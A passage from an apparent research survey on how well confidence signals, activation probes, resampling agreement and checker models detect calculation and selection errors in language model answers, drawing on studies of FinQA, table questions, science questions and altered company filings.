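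Here $z$ is an activation and $P$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two verdicts. If an activation differs by 0.2 between the prompts and $P$ changes by 3 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, so it can be wrong for some connections. The researchers then added connections, starting with the highest-ranked, until these alone reproduced 99 to 101% of the full model's score gap. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total.

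Many of the selected connections involve attention heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which compare the digits in the calculation with the digits in the conclusion. When the two numbers are 16 and 13, one such head responds strongly to the matching first digits but not to the second digits. When they are 16 and 16, or 13 and 13, it responds strongly to both. The head detects whether the two numbers agree, regardless of whether either is right.

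The researchers also changed the heads' behavior directly. They ran a model on a repeated error but gave its consistency heads the attention pattern from a solution with only one wrong number. Changing between two and six heads greatly improved detection in all four models. The test shows that these heads can control the verdict, but because the researchers multiplied the inserted pattern by more than three, it doesn't show how much the heads contribute at normal strength.

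The correct sum doesn't help because the model computes it too late. The consistency heads are mostly in the middle layers, while a probe could read the correct sum reliably only from the upper layers. An attention head in a middle layer reads earlier tokens only as they stood when they entered that layer, so it can't use what the upper layers computed about them. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5 and added them in layer 1, detection of repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Two other models also improved a lot, but Llama only modestly.

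The timing explanation doesn't account for all the differences between models. Phi-3-Mini fits the explanation because it has some information about the correct sum in its middle layers and detects the most repeated errors. Qwen-2.5-Math also has some of this information in its middle layers, but it detects the fewest repeated errors.

These results matter for P(True) because it also requires an immediate verdict on a finished answer. A model normally copies the result of its calculation into its conclusion, so when it makes a mistake, the same wrong result tends to appear in both places. If the model writes the sum out again before giving a verdict, the correct result may appear in the text, and the consistency heads can then compare it with the answer. The experiment didn't allow this extra step.

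### Correct sums behind wrong answers

A probe can use information that the model does not use in its own verdict. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on three-digit sums such as 327 + 471. They used probes to read its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. The model was wrong on 3,329 of 319,972 sums, about 1%. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these errors, so the probes predicted only that digit.

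One probe predicted the digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct digit. In the last layers, both were more than 90% accurate on a set that included many wrong answers. A probe that treated digits as points on a straight line failed, but one that treated them as angles on a circle worked well. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) had already described a related pattern, in which numbers lie along a helix.

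The probe for the correct digit might have been doing the addition itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5, where the digits of both operands could be read with 88 to 100% accuracy. Probes on the early layers still couldn't predict the sum well, although the information needed to calculate it was there. This suggests that the probes on later layers read a result the model had computed. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model doesn't fully use, than a clean copy of it.

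An error detector can compare the two predicted digits and flag the sum if they differ. The best detectors were right about 95% of the time on a test set in which half the answers were wrong. Precision would be much lower in normal use, because the model makes few errors. In 10,000 sums, a detector that correctly classified 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers would catch 99 of the 104 errors but also flag about 495 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

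The detectors also worked on word problems. Sun and colleagues took addition-only problems from GSM8K, replaced the numbers with three-digit ones and told the model to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps. When the model could phrase its steps freely, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

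Finally, the researchers used a detector to decide which steps the model should redo. Out of 685 steps, it flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. Roughly half the steps were wrong, so the detector probably missed nearly half of the errors. The researchers then sent the model a message such as "That step looks suspicious", and the model recalculated the step. With the best messages, the model fixed 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. A calculator would have fixed all the flagged errors, so the detector is more useful than this repair method.

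Neither experiment covers the mistake in the margin example, where the model uses the wrong formula but does the arithmetic correctly. Consistency heads would detect the same number in the working and the conclusion. A probe that compares the model's result with the correct result of the written calculation would get 25 for both. A probe could catch the error only if the activations contained some sign that the model should have weighted the margins by revenue, and a probe for sums isn't trained to detect that.

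### Traces in the token probabilities

Calculation errors often leave a trace in token probabilities. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) studied how GPT-3.5, a model from the early ChatGPT period, added seven- to nine-digit numbers. The model split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas forced the usual grouping, 8,302,080, and raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%.

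Most of the errors occurred when the sum had more digits than either number being added. When the numbers were written without commas, the model got only 8.25% of these sums right. In nearly every wrong answer, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. Singh and Strouse estimated the entropy of the model's token probabilities and got 2.066 for wrong answers and 2.061 for right ones. Ten equally likely options would give 2.30, so the model was close to picking the fourth digit at random, even when it got the digit right.

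Entropy couldn't separate right from wrong answers within this group, but it could help identify the group. On other sums, right answers had an entropy of only about 0.03. A monitor that flagged every answer with an entropy above 1 would catch nearly all the answers in the difficult group, and more than nine in ten of those flagged answers would be wrong.

Almost all the remaining errors were off by one in a single digit. The entropy was about 0.45 for these errors and 0.03 for right answers. The second most likely token was correct in all 53 such errors that the model made without commas. Token probabilities would be a good signal for these mistakes.

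In newer results on longer solutions, entropy is also a useful but imperfect signal of error. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), four models had higher entropy at the tokens where their main types of reasoning error occurred. In *REWIND* (2026), mean entropy over all tokens separated right from wrong answers to 500 competition mathematics questions with an AUROC of 0.746. But wrong answers had lower entropy on questions that the model seldom answered correctly. This would be expected if some of those errors came from a wrong method that the model used repeatedly.

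### Sums inside word problems

Some models make more arithmetic mistakes inside a written solution than when given the same calculation alone. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers in 100 GSM8K questions with others of the same length or with larger ones, up to the millions. They tested nine models, then asked again for the calculations that each model got wrong at the two smallest scales, this time without the word problems. They report that the models did significantly better.

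The size of the improvement is hard to determine because the published counts aren't labeled as right or wrong answers. For GPT-4o at the second scale, the count is 20 out of 40, so half the errors disappeared either way. For Llama 3.2 3B, it is 127 out of 1,480, so either 9% or 91% of the errors disappeared. The test also included only calculations that a model had already missed, so the model's score could only go up. A fairer comparison would also repeat the calculations that the model got right in the word problems, since it might miss some of those when they are presented alone.

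Still, the result shows that spot checks can mislead. If an operator tests a suspicious sum by giving the same model the bare calculation, a correct answer doesn't show that the model got it right in the original solution. The operator also has to check that the new answer matches the number the user received.

Shrestha and colleagues also separated arithmetic slips from errors of logic, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. They had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a program, and they counted the error as a slip of arithmetic or copying if the program gave the correct answer. People who checked 200 of these classifications agreed with 197. The reasoning model o3-mini made 3 slips and 30 logical errors in 600 answers. Its logical errors stayed between 4 and 6 per hundred answers at every scale, so a few difficult questions may account for many of them. In this test, better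 arithmetic removed most of the slips, and most of the remaining errors were logical ones that a calculator wouldn't fix.

### Larger models and deployed systems

Larger models still make mistakes on long numbers when they work without tools. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition, and all did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Two types of mistake made up 63 to 92% of the errors, depending on the model. In one, the model misaligned the two numbers. In the other, it carried when two digits added to 9, or failed to carry when they added to 10. Sums of 9 and 10 are the cases closest to the threshold in the account by Wen and colleagues.

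The carrying mistakes were largely consistent with a fixed, independent chance of error $p$ at each close call, so a sum with $n$ close calls is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.02$ and ten close calls, that is 82%. If these mistakes are random on each attempt, resampling should reveal many of them. The alignment mistakes often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, possibly because of how the models split numbers into tokens. A model could repeat such a mistake in every sample.

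*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) may be more relevant to aggregation errors. It attributes errors to imprecise attention in tasks with many similar tokens, and its formula for the error rate matched test results for DeepSeek R1 and Gemini models in several cases. A long column of figures also has many similar tokens, so imprecise attention could cause a model to skip or repeat rows, although the evidence comes from other tasks.

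*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) examined a reasoning model trained on a task where the prompt contains the target number. Disabling certain attention heads stopped the model from verifying its answers, and a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters has similar components. This check also relies on a number already in the text, and a question about a company's margin usually provides no such target.

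Probes can work on reasoning models too. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict from activations whether intermediate answers were correct. Stopping the reasoning once the probe accepted an answer used 24% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.95 for a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model, measured on only 100 problems. In one solution, the model used 30 instead of 7 for the days in a week and rated its confidence 5 out of 5, but the probe gave the solution a high error score.

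A probe can also become less reliable when the model makes a mistake. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes on correct solutions by Qwen3-8B to recognize which kind of step the model was performing. The probes were significantly worse at recognizing arithmetic steps that contained errors. This is a reason to include wrong solutions when training a monitor, although these probes were identifying types of step rather than errors.

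The experiments that change activations give good evidence about what causes a verdict in a particular small model. They can't show how often a deployed system misses errors, because that depends on the model, the questions and the tools it can use. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that production models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations. A tool prevents most slips, but the model can still choose the wrong formula. For operators who can read a model's activations, the more relevant test is whether probes detect errors on realistic questions, as Wang tried with financial filings.

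## How confidence signals score on financial, table and science questions

Wang tested confidence signals and activation probes on financial questions with three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA, writing out their reasoning first, and Wang then resampled the answers eight times. On FinQA, to save computing, Wang resampled all of each model's wrong answers but only 1,500 of its right ones, and weighted those 1,500 to represent all the right answers.

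| Model (FinQA) | Answers that are wrong | Answers that are unanimous | Unanimous answers that are wrong | Errors that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 36% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 72% | 20% | 44% |

When all eight resamples match the answer, it is still wrong about one time in five. If a company used Qwen3-8B and had its staff check every answer where at least one resample disagreed, they would check 18% of the answers and miss 62% of the errors. Llama is the least accurate of the three models, but its answers vary a lot, so checking for disagreement catches most of its mistakes.

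The models did better on the simpler TAT-QA questions, where unanimous errors made up 4 to 7% of all answers, compared with 5 to 19% on FinQA.

### Confidence scores on company filings

Token log-probabilities and P(True) take much less compute than resampling each answer eight times. Wang compared these two kinds of signal with a probe. The table gives AUROCs on FinQA, first over all answers and then over unanimous answers only. The combined column shows results for a classifier trained on three log-probability scores and P(True).

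| Model | Best cheap signal, all answers | Probe, all answers | Best cheap signal, unanimous | Combined signals, unanimous | Probe, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The low-compute signals score worse on unanimous answers, and for Llama they are close to chance. The probe's score drops much less. On these answers, it beats the best low-compute signal by 0.13 to 0.15, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero for all three models.

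The evidence from TAT-QA is weaker. On unanimous answers, the best low-compute signal scored 0.59 to 0.63 and the probe scored 0.68 to 0.71, but each model had only 44 to 74 unanimous errors, and for two of the three models the interval for the difference between the two scores includes zero. On answers with some disagreement, the combined signals scored slightly higher than the probe.

The probe's AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 is well above chance, but only roughly 0.07 to 0.14 above that of a baseline probe Wang trained on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. That copy had learned nothing about language or arithmetic, so the baseline probe must have used surface features of the text, perhaps its length or the presence of certain words, to score 0.625. The comparison is approximate because the baseline comes from a pilot with 800 questions and isn't restricted to unanimous answers.

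It's also unclear how much the probe gains from the answer. A version run before the model had written anything, using only the question and the filing, scored 0.70 to 0.73 on unanimous FinQA answers. Including the answer added 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and no measurable amount for Llama. Most of the probe's ability therefore seems to come from detecting questions that the model tends to get wrong. That is useful for deciding what to review, but it is weaker evidence about a particular answer, such as the 25% margin, because the probe would give a similar warning if the model happened to use the right formula this time.

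When Wang trained the probe on one question set and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the signals that take little compute. To use the probe, an operator would need graded answers from the task at hand, and probably more whenever the task changed.

### Wrong operations and wrong inputs

Wang also sorted the unanimous errors on FinQA by type and measured how well the signals separated each type from unanimous correct answers.

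| Type of error | Share of unanimous errors | Combined cheap signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 38–53% | 0.50–0.56 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Selection | 27–38% | 0.57–0.69 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Sign | 11–12% | 0.47–0.61 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Scale | 3–4% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.72–0.73 |
| No answer given | 4–10% | 0.84–0.96 | 0.83–0.98 |

Ranges run across the three models, except that Llama had too few scale errors and refusals to score.

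Calculation errors are the most common type, and the confidence signals that take little compute hardly detect them. These signals do better on selection errors, possibly because a model choosing between two similar lines of a filing may give both some probability, even if it picks the same one each time. A model that applies the wrong formula may have no close alternative.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, notes that even when the tokens of a wrong answer are highly likely, earlier tokens in the working may have low probability. This is a reason to score the working as well as the answer. However, Wang's combined signals, which include the mean over the whole text, scored no higher than 0.56 on calculation errors.

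Because Wang's sorting rule is only approximate, the true gap between calculation and selection errors could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

### What reviewers would catch

Wang measured what share of the FinQA errors staff would find if they reviewed 20% of the answers. Choosing those answers at random would find 20% of the errors.

| Model | P(True) | Combined cheap signals | Probe | Perfect ranking |
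|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All errors** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 38% | 45% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 38% | 44% | 63% |
| **Unanimous errors** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 25% | 40% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 11% | 26% | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 22% | 33% | |

The last column is the most that any ranking could achieve, since these models make more mistakes than staff could review.

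For Qwen, reviewers who use P(True) or the combined signals to choose which answers to check find nearly twice as many errors as they would by checking at random, but only slightly more unanimous errors. For Llama, they find fewer unanimous errors than they would by checking at random, because they spend nearly all their time on answers that look uncertain. This matters little for Llama, since only 13% of its errors are unanimous, but it would matter much more for a model like Qwen.

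If reviewers used the probe to choose which of Qwen's answers to check, about two thirds of the answers they checked would be wrong, but they would still miss 55% of all errors. Wang also tried splitting the review budget between the answers with the worst probe scores and those that scored worst on signals that take little compute, but this didn't reliably improve on the probe alone.

If reviewers check the 5% of Qwen's unanimous answers that the probe ranks as most suspicious, 79% of the answers they check are wrong, and they find 17% of all errors among the unanimous answers. If they check the top 30%, they find 60% of the errors, and 45% of the answers they check are wrong. The probe is therefore good at finding a small number of wrong answers quickly, but it can't establish that the remaining answers are correct.

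### Repeated errors on science facts

Tan and colleagues measured several detectors on unanimous and variable errors separately. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on SciQ and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each model they built two test sets with the same right answers and the same number of wrong ones. In one set the errors were unanimous over 15 resamples, and in the other they varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two question sets.

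| Detector | Variable errors | Unanimous errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on two models, trained on the same question set | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

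Semantic entropy by definition cannot detect unanimous errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so the drop in the other signals is more informative. The model also tends to give these wrong answers a high probability and to approve them when asked. P(True) is still somewhat useful for unanimous errors on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.68 to 0.75, but it scored only 0.53 to 0.66 on SciQ.

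The last row of the table is a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything, and a separate probe on its activations scores the answer. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{answering model}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}}.$$

Tan and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data. For Qwen2.5-7B on unanimous SciQ errors, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised this to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, which leaves out the answering model's own activations.

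The verifier presumably helps because it encodes some facts correctly that the answering model gets wrong. SciQ and TriviaQA mostly ask for facts, not calculations, so the benefit may not extend to calculation errors. A verifier would help with the 25% margin only if its activations reflected that the margins need weighting by revenue, and a second model could easily take the same unweighted average as the first. These results, like the finding that unanimous errors don't become rarer with model size, come from models released in 2024.

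### Scientific calculation

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about agreement. They collected 685,000 long responses from 12 open models. The question sets included SciBench, which has college-level science problems that require formulas and units, GSM8K and another set of school word problems, and multiple-choice science sets such as the graduate-level GPQA. For each model and set, they took 250 questions and sampled ten responses to each prompt.

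Only agreement between final answers was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong, though the gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest sets. P(True) was often close to 1 and had no meaningful relation to accuracy. Müller and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which led many models to put nearly all their probability on a single option. A score that is always near 1 can't rank answers, and adjusting it later can't restore the lost information.

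A fourth method, claim-conditioned probability, multiplies together a confidence for every token in the response. Instruction-tuned models wrote about 1,000 tokens per SciBench answer. Even if each token had a confidence of 0.99, the product would be about 0.00004, so right and wrong answers both end up near zero.

If agreement is well calibrated, unanimous answers should almost always be right, but Wang found that they were wrong much more often than that on FinQA. Part of the difference may come from how the studies summarize their results. Müller and colleagues report the correlation between confidence and accuracy across levels of confidence. Suppose answers with 50% agreement are right 40% of the time, and accuracy rises linearly to 80% for unanimous answers. The correlation would be 1 even though a fifth of the unanimous answers are wrong.

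That can't be the whole explanation, because their calibration plots also show confidence close to accuracy. Unanimous errors were probably less common on these questions than on FinQA. School word problems are easier than FinQA for most of these models. In the multiple-choice sets, the model judged each of the four options separately instead of producing a number, so the ten responses agreed or disagreed on whether a given option was correct.

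Müller and colleagues note that agreement fails when there are repeated shared errors, though they found no sign that such errors were widespread in their tests. But good average calibration can hide a wrong formula that a model repeats on a few problems, and their main results don't separate calculation errors from other mistakes.

### Agreement across table formats

Voss provides the strongest evidence for agreement signals. The study covers five commercial and open models on 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions and 836 from TableBench. The table gives AUROCs on TableBench, and a dash marks a combination Voss didn't test.

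| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement across formats | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.85 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.77 | – | – | – |

Every agreement signal scored at least 0.78, while the models' assessments of their own answers ranged from 0.42 to 0.77. Gemini's P(True) was worse than chance. On the easier WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% but was right 76% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.52.

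Agreement across formats is measured by giving the model the same table in different formats with randomness turned off, so a change in the answer must come from how the model processes the layout. For example, a model might count the rows of a long table correctly in CSV but miscount them in HTML, where each row contains many more tokens.

Changing the format can expose an error that the model would repeat in every resample of a single format. Agreement across formats and self-consistency seem to catch partly different mistakes. For Llama-3.3-70B on half of the WikiTableQuestions sample, agreement across formats scored 0.73 and self-consistency 0.74, but a weighted average of the two scored 0.81. Combining them takes nine model calls per question instead of four or five.

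Voss reports that accuracy exceeds 85% when all four formats agree and falls below 40% when fewer than three do. Even with full agreement, then, up to 15% of answers are wrong, close to the lowest rate that Wang found with eight resamples. The formats can agree on a wrong answer when the model repeats the same mistake in each, such as taking a plain average of two margins.

Many of the questions require aggregation, and a rough automatic classification found that aggregation errors were the most common type for all four models that Voss analyzed this way. For Llama-3.3-70B, on the 883 WikiTableQuestions items that involved a count or a sum, agreement across formats had an AUROC of 0.73, about the same as on simple lookups, while stated confidence scored 0.52. So agreement can detect some aggregation errors. Many aggregation errors are probably skipped or repeated rows, which can change with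 the layout or the random seed. Voss doesn't report how many were wrong operations that the model repeated every time.

Voss found something similar to Wang's result with probes. Combining Llama's stated confidence with facts about the question, such as the size of the table and whether the question called for an operation like a sum, raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.62 without adding any information about the answer. Llama was more likely to answer incorrectly when a question involved an operation or a long table. A monitor that flagged every sum over a long table would catch some errors, but it would also flag every such sum that was correct.

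Agreement can also help a system choose a better answer. In *STaR*, Zhang and Luo (2025) trained small models on table questions, including FinQA, and sampled eight solutions per question. They scored each candidate answer by its share of the samples and by the token confidence of the solutions that led to it. They gave more than half of the weight to the single most confident solution, in case the right answer appeared only once or twice. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 1 to 7 points over a single answer, and from 46% to 50% on FinQA. A plain majority vote might have given some of the same gain, but the reported comparison was only with a single answer.

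The samples in that study also show how common unanimous errors could be at most. For Zhang and Luo's 8-billion-parameter model, at least one of eight samples was right on about 96% of WikiTableQuestions items, so the model could have made the same mistake in all eight on at most about 4%. The model had trained on questions from the same dataset, which may be why this figure is so low.

### Patterns in token probabilities

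*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a small network to process an answer's log-probabilities in order instead of averaging them. At each token, the network receives the log-probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives, 20 in all, and five measures calculated from them, such as how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. It then classifies the whole response as sound or faulty.

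The test included 1,004 solutions to mathematics problems and 250 answers to object-counting questions. In one counting question, a person has a peach, a strawberry, a banana, a carrot, two apples and four grapes, and asks how many fruits that makes. The response makes a selection error by including the carrot, then an arithmetic slip by adding 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 to get 11 instead of 10. The right answer is 9.

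Shapiro and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for faulty responses with the F1 for sound ones. Macro-F1 has no fixed chance level, so the table includes the scores of a detector that calls every response faulty and one that calls every response sound. These two scores are calculated from the share of faulty responses.

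| Detector | Mathematics | Object counting |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every response faulty | 42 | 24 |
| Calls every response sound | 22 | 40 |
| Average log-probability (as perplexity) | 44 | 24 |
| HALT with Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 77 |
| HALT with Qwen 2.5 7B | 63 | 33 |

With Llama's log-probabilities, the network did well on both tasks, although its training data contained no mathematics or counting problems. Using the average log-probability was hardly better than calling everything faulty, so the order and shape of the probabilities contain information that the average loses. With Qwen's log-probabilities, however, the network did worse on counting than a detector that calls everything sound. The method depends on the model, and a network trained on one model's log-probabilities did much worse on the other's.

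Shapiro and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen finished responses written by other models and recorded the probability that Llama or Qwen assigned to each token. The test is therefore closer to a check by a second model than to a measure of the answering model's own confidence. Llama may assign a low probability to another model's wrong sum even if it would assign a high probability to a wrong sum of its own. Shapiro and colleagues also tested text that Llama had written, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.90, but those tests covered reading comprehension, general questions and summaries. The method has not been tested on calculation errors that the answering model itself repeats.

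### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Voss concludes that agreement is a good signal for table questions, while Wang finds many errors that it can't detect, as do Tan and colleagues. These findings are compatible, because Voss scores agreement over all answers and the other two studies examine unanimous errors separately. An overall score depends heavily on what share of the errors are unanimous, as the weighted formula for AUROC showed.

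Wang also measured self-consistency over all FinQA answers, and the results vary widely between models. Each score can be split into its two parts using the published counts. The last two columns compare each kind of error with all the right answers.

| Model | Self-consistency, all answers | Errors that are unanimous | AUROC on unanimous errors | AUROC on variable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 62% | 0.46 | 0.97 |
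| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 13% | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 44% | 0.43 | 0.96 |

Llama has the lowest score on each kind of error, but it has the highest overall score, only because so few of its errors are unanimous. Two researchers using the same method on the same questions could report that self-consistency works well (0.82) or poorly (0.65), depending only on which model they chose.

Question difficulty has a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer in all four formats to 61% of the WikiTableQuestions items but only 29% of the TableBench items. Agreement across formats scored 0.75 on WikiTableQuestions and 0.85 on TableBench. The models got 57 to 73% of TableBench answers wrong, and many of those answers varied across formats, which makes errors easier to separate from correct answers than when a model is usually right and consistent.

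If the 85% accuracy Voss reports for full agreement applies to DeepSeek-V3 on WikiTableQuestions, up to 9% of the model's answers there were wrong in all four formats. That would be about a third of its errors, between Wang's figures for Llama and Gemma. Agreement can therefore have an AUROC of 0.75 and still be unable to detect a large group of errors.

The kind of calculation matters too. A model counting rows in a Wikipedia table is prone to slips, which tend to vary between attempts. FinQA questions involve changes, ratios and shares of a total, where a model can use the wrong denominator or base year, calculate correctly from there, and make the same mistake every time. This would explain why agreement does better on table questions, but no study has compared the two kinds of question using the same models and signals.

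The studies also disagree about self-assessment. For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, P(True) scored 0.69 and self-consistency 0.65, whereas Voss found that self-consistency scored higher on tables. When a model repeats most of its errors, asking it to judge its answer can be more useful than asking the question again.

All of these models are small or superseded. The three that Wang tested have 8 to 9 billion parameters, and Wang turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. The five that Voss tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the open models that Müller and colleagues tested are about as old. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but their scores on easy benchmarks don't show whether the remaining mistakes vary.

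Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave 87 open problems in geometric analysis to a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, and compared its stated chances of success with the results. The stated chances were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it solved (AUROC 0.71). Proving an open conjecture has little in common with calculating a ratio from a filing, so this result is only weak evidence about calculation errors.

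The test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova is more relevant. They found that 83% of the FinQA errors were highly consistent. They defined consistency more loosely than Wang did, but these two models still seem closer to Qwen3-8B than to Llama-3.1-8B. If that is also true of other recent models, the AUROC of 0.82 for Llama is a poor guide to how well self-consistency would work on filings today.

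## Tests with deliberately inserted errors

In most of the studies so far, the models made their own mistakes, and researchers had to classify them afterwards. Researchers can instead insert an error into a correct document and test whether a checker finds it. Most of these tests use a language model as the checker, so they also show what an operator would gain by asking a second model to look for errors.

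For example, a researcher could take the accounts of the two-segment company, raise segment A's profit from 90 to 95 and leave the total at 130. The researcher knows the place, type and size of the error, so they can tell whether the checker found it. Running the checker on the original accounts too shows how often it raises a false alarm.

Inserted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes. The altered accounts contradict themselves, because 95 and 40 don't add up to 130. A model that wrongly calculates a margin of 25% will usually use 25% in later steps, such as a profit forecast, so the later figures agree with the wrong one.

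The researcher also decides how hard the errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had to make them harder to find because the models found the first ones too easily. In the final version, the best model found 71, but its success rate on mistakes in ordinary papers could be much higher or lower.

### One altered figure in a company's accounts

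*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) changes one figure at a time in the annual filings of 43 S&P 500 companies, by 0.5% to 20%. The errors fall into four categories. An arithmetic error changes a line item or subtotal so that the parts no longer add up. A cross-statement error makes two statements disagree, for instance about net income. A year-over-year error makes this year's opening balance differ from last year's closing balance. A magnitude error changes a single figure by a controlled amount to test how large an error must be before a checker notices it.

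The test for language models had 105 sets of statements, 43 clean and 62 with one error each. The prompt listed common accounting relationships to check, with an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. Fourteen models completed the test.

| Checker | Errors found | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
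| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Program with fixed rules | 52% | 0% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged 95 to 100% of the clean statements. Seven of those nine flagged every statement, so catching all the errors doesn't show that they could tell wrong statements from clean ones. Llama 4 Scout did little better, since it flagged clean statements almost as often as wrong ones.

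Most of the false alarms came from correct arithmetic. GPT-4.1 raised 41, and in 39 of them it had found a real difference between figures, but the difference had an innocent explanation. For example, the cash, receivables and inventory in Cisco's statement add up to $18.2 billion, while total current assets are $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 reported the $16.8 billion difference as an error, but it consists of assets that the simplified statement doesn't list. A calculator wouldn't have helped, because it would have confirmed the difference.

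The prompt may have caused some of the false alarms, because its checklist includes simplified sums that hold only if every line is visible. Panda wrote another prompt that warns about missing lines but did not compare the models on it, so it's unclear how many false alarms a better prompt would prevent. MiniMax M2.5, one of the seven models that flagged everything, also did so with two other prompts.

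Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is partly due to a flaw in the test. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures as a real filing would, the model found 79.0% of the errors, still with no false alarms. But 43 clean statements are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 8.2%. If ten of 1,000 statements contained an error, the model would find about eight of them, and at an 8.2% false alarm rate it would also flag about 81 correct statements.

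An operator can't assume that a newer version will do as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every clean statement under the same prompt.

### Why missing lines limit any checker

Panda also wrote a program that checks 15 accounting relationships and flags any mismatch above 0.01%. Across all 1,942 altered statements, it found 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms.

| Category | Errors the program found |
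|---|---|
| Cross-statement | 100% |
| Magnitude | 32% |
| Arithmetic | 31% |
| Year-over-year | 14% |

At this threshold, the size of an error has almost no effect on whether the program catches it. It catches a 0.5% change in a figure it has a rule for, but misses a 20% change in a figure without one.

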